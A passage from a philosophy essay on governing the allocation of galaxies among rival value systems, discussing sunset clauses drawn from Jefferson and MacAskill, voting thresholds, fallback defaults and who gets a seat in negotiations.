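The principle also assumes a community with aims of its own, which its members can discover through polls and public debate if they are in doubt. The holders of W, X and V might share very few aims. Most of the people affected by an allocation don't exist yet, so the fourth premise asks whether people today can imagine them consenting. If Williams is right about unnoticed wrongs, people today may be badly mistaken about what their descendants could accept.

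### Rules that lapse unless renewed

Temporary agreements are easier to reach, and mistakes in them do less damage. In his Forethought essay on improving the future, MacAskill supports sunset clauses like Williams' and quotes a letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison. Jefferson wrote that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living, and that enforcing one for longer would be "an act of force and not of right". MacAskill also cites the interim agreements that launched the Intelsat satellite network.

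An expiry date changes which side has to win a vote. Suppose a council of 100 delegates needs 60 votes to pass anything, and 45 of them want to exclude V while 55 don't. The 55 can't repeal a permanent exclusion, but the 45 can't renew one that expires. With a threshold of 51, the 55 would win either way, so an expiry date matters most under rules that favour the status quo.

The outcome then depends on what happens after a rule lapses. If the authority's ban on settlement expires and anyone may leave, W's holders can refuse to renew it and bargain from the position in the second row of the table, where they get 74 galaxies. If the ban continues until the parties agree on something else, they get 50. W's holders would therefore want the ban to expire, and V's holders would want it to continue. The parties could agree on a different fallback, such as equal shares, but W's holders have no reason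 to accept one that leaves them with 24 fewer galaxies.

They might accept it if they didn't yet know that they would have the fastest ships. Buchanan and Tullock's argument about uncertainty works better at that stage, which is a good reason to start early. MacAskill suggests that public discussion now could set defaults for later negotiations between countries and companies.

Nineteen years may also be the wrong length. A message could reach a colony and return in that time only if the colony was within 9.5 light years. On the other hand, AI could pack a century of change into a few years, so MacAskill proposes that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. This would adjust the term to the pace of thought, but whoever owned the most computers could end it sooner.

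### Who gets to agree

Someone has to decide who takes part before any of these procedures can start. Choosing the procedure by vote doesn't avoid this, because someone must first decide who votes. If V's holders have a vote, they already have some power over the future, and if they don't, other people will decide their share. Bargaining also excludes some values. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model excludes any moral theory that judges each risky option only by its worst outcome, because the model requires theories to weigh outcomes by their probability. A group that believes its holy places must never be traded may refuse to bargain at all.

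Munger and Vanberg reply that anyone who calls a unanimous agreement illegitimate needs some other measure of legitimacy. That measure will usually come from one of the value systems in dispute. Buchanan himself objected when we "impose our private values as criteria for social change". The reply is strong against someone who wants to replace agreement with their own view of what is good. It is weaker against V's holders if they accepted 5 galaxies under threat, because most of the value systems in dispute would condemn the threat.

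The best reply is that giving a group a place in the negotiations is much less dangerous than giving it a galaxy. If the authority wrongly gives V's holders two delegates out of eight, the others may have to make some bad compromises, but nobody has yet created any suffering beings. If it wrongly leaves them out, the council may lose the only people who would defend the thing of great worth. A cautious authority could therefore admit almost everyone to the negotiations while staying strict about who receives a share. This works only if no group has a veto, since two delegates could block everything if decisions had to be unanimous.

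Setting the default by agreement also does nothing for those who can't take part in the negotiation. The beings who might suffer in V's galaxy don't exist yet, so someone would have to appoint delegates to speak for them, and the holders of W, X and V would probably disagree about whom to appoint.
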